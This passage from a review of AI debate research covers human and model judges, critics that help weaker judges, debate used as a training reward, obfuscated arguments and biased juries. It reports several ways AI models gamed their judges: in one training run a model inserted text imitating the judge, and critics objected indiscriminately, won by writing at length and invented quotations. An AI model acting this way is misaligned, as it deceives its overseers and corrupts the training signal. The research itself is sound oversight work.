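| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, main experiment | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 18 | 14 |

Of the three groups that read debates, only the one in the main experiment improved significantly after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, though, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. In total, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

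It is less certain that debate is better than consultancy. Only 80 people judged a consultancy, and the 10-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

People who started with a false belief gained the most. Across the three groups, their accuracy on the specific question rose from 28% to 44%, while accuracy among those who started with a true belief rose from 65% to 70%. But those who started with a false belief had more room to improve, and their gain was not significant in any single experiment. Even after the debate, their accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing.

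Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 with consultancy, and from 58 to 68 with debate in the main experiment. After a debate, confident verdicts were more often right. In the main experiment and the discussions among people, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of 75 or more. A developer could use the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, although about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

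Combining verdicts helped a little. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time. That is about what voting alone should produce, since the majority of three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would be right about 63% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65%. Discussion among people again raised their confidence but barely changed their accuracy.

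The questions may have made debate look easier than it would be in practice. The debater with the false statement had to deny that a whole technology existed, for example by arguing that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A wrong answer about a drug dose would usually be subtler. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists check them.

### Model judges on the same questions

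Model judges did not benefit as consistently. The table shows their accuracy before and after the debate when the researchers simply asked for a verdict. Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
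| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, since one model did improve. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which did worse after the debate, was right far more often than the people. The models' training data probably included most of these facts, so they probably needed no help, just as model graders do well without a reference answer on questions they can answer themselves. The test is weaker evidence about questions the model judge can't answer itself.

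The three small models at the bottom of the table often based their verdicts on the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%. Asking again with the order swapped would reveal many of these unreliable verdicts.

To create judges with false beliefs, the researchers also told models what to believe. The results were again mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60% overall, but Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed, because it improved slightly when given a true belief and got worse when given a false one. This is weak evidence about how models revise their beliefs, because the instructions told them to answer from the assigned view but also to change it if the arguments were good enough. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

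### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) found larger gains for model judges. Its tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so its only disadvantage was being less capable than the debater. On the puzzles, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5% by itself, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

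One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another, the critic, decided whether it agreed. Both then argued their positions, so neither model had to defend an assigned answer, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The table gives the change in macro-F1, the measure that OpenAI used for its HealthBench grader, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

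| Task | Debater | Judge | Change from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points, which is probably the safer estimate. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more valuable improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake.

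Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. For example, a critic might give an input that it claims makes a program fail, and the judge could work through the code to see whether it does. In the correct post-debate verdicts the researchers examined, judges in the successful pairs did their own checking at least 91% of the time. Judges in the other two pairs did so 16% to 53% of the time, even though they had checked more often when there was no critic.

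The study had only five pairs, and in each one both conditions held or both failed, so it can't show whether one condition would be enough. It also tested only subjects where a program can check the answer. The second condition may be hard to meet in medicine, because a judge can't repeat a clinical trial the way they can trace a program by hand, and would need sources as well as arguments.

One critique produced almost all the gain, and later rounds hardly changed the verdicts. On the programming problems, a second proposer arguing for its own solution was not an adequate substitute for the critic. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by asking a strong model for one independent objection before the judge decides.

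### Using the verdict as a reward

Better verdicts don't guarantee better training, because a model can learn to exploit its judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (August 2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the reward rose but accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

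In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. If the judge gave a solution 0.75, the critic received 0.25. Accuracy now stayed near its peak, and the peak was slightly higher:

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, or about 45%. The stability matters more than that gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

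Debate didn't make the critic honest, however. It learned to object to nearly everything, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. With no limit on length, it won almost every debate by writing more, so the researchers capped its critiques at 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the first side reply kept that weaker judge more accurate, so an extra round may help more during training than it did for Elasky and colleagues, who did no training.

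### Hidden flaws and biased judges

A debater can't expose a false claim if it can't find the mistake. In an *obfuscated argument*, a false conclusion rests on so many plausible steps that nobody can locate the wrong one. Suppose an argument that a drug is safe has 100 steps, one of them false, and the opponent has time to check five. The opponent has a 5% chance of finding the error, even if it has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong. If it doesn't find the error, it can answer a detailed argument with only a vague doubt, and the judge has to decide between them.

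Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 as a reply. The prover divides its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability rather than having to name the false one. The prover then challenges one probability as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

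In the example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. But a sound argument with 100 necessary steps would look just as doubtful. The method therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on very small changes in these probabilities. The method is a theoretical proposal, and the experiments described here used simpler procedures.

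Another objection is that rhetoric aimed at common biases can shift people's verdicts towards the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

Some researchers have suggested using juries, since judges with different biases might correct each other. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of seven model judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on panels that mixed several models and assigned personalities. On panels made up of copies of one model, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, and outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personalities, it is unclear what caused their improvement. Mixed panels also might not help against a trick that works on every judge.

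### Questions that experts have not settled

All these experiments used questions with an accepted answer, because the researchers needed one to score the judges. They don't show what debate does when experts disagree, for example about how quickly to raise a patient's dose of methotrexate.

Carro and colleagues explain that most debate research has the same restriction. The one exception they name is their own 2025 study of subjective questions, but it measured whether models argue more persuasively for views they already hold, not whether the judges' opinions improved. Another study used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which are controversial among the public, but the researchers chose claims that reliable sources could verify.

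The usual rules would also work poorly for unsettled questions, because the judge has to pick a winner even when both answers are defensible. The better debater might win every time, and training on those verdicts would teach the model to sound certain. Ambiguous questions already cause a similar problem. Kenton and colleagues (2024) examined 12 mistakes on a test of common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer had interpreted it to suit its case.

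Researchers could add "experts disagree" as a third answer and have one debater argue for it. They could then test the procedure on questions where surveys have recorded how specialists are divided. Simply allowing a draw may not be enough. In preliminary tests on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debates with draws did no better than training without a critic, although the problems had definite answers, so the judge had no good reason to declare a draw.
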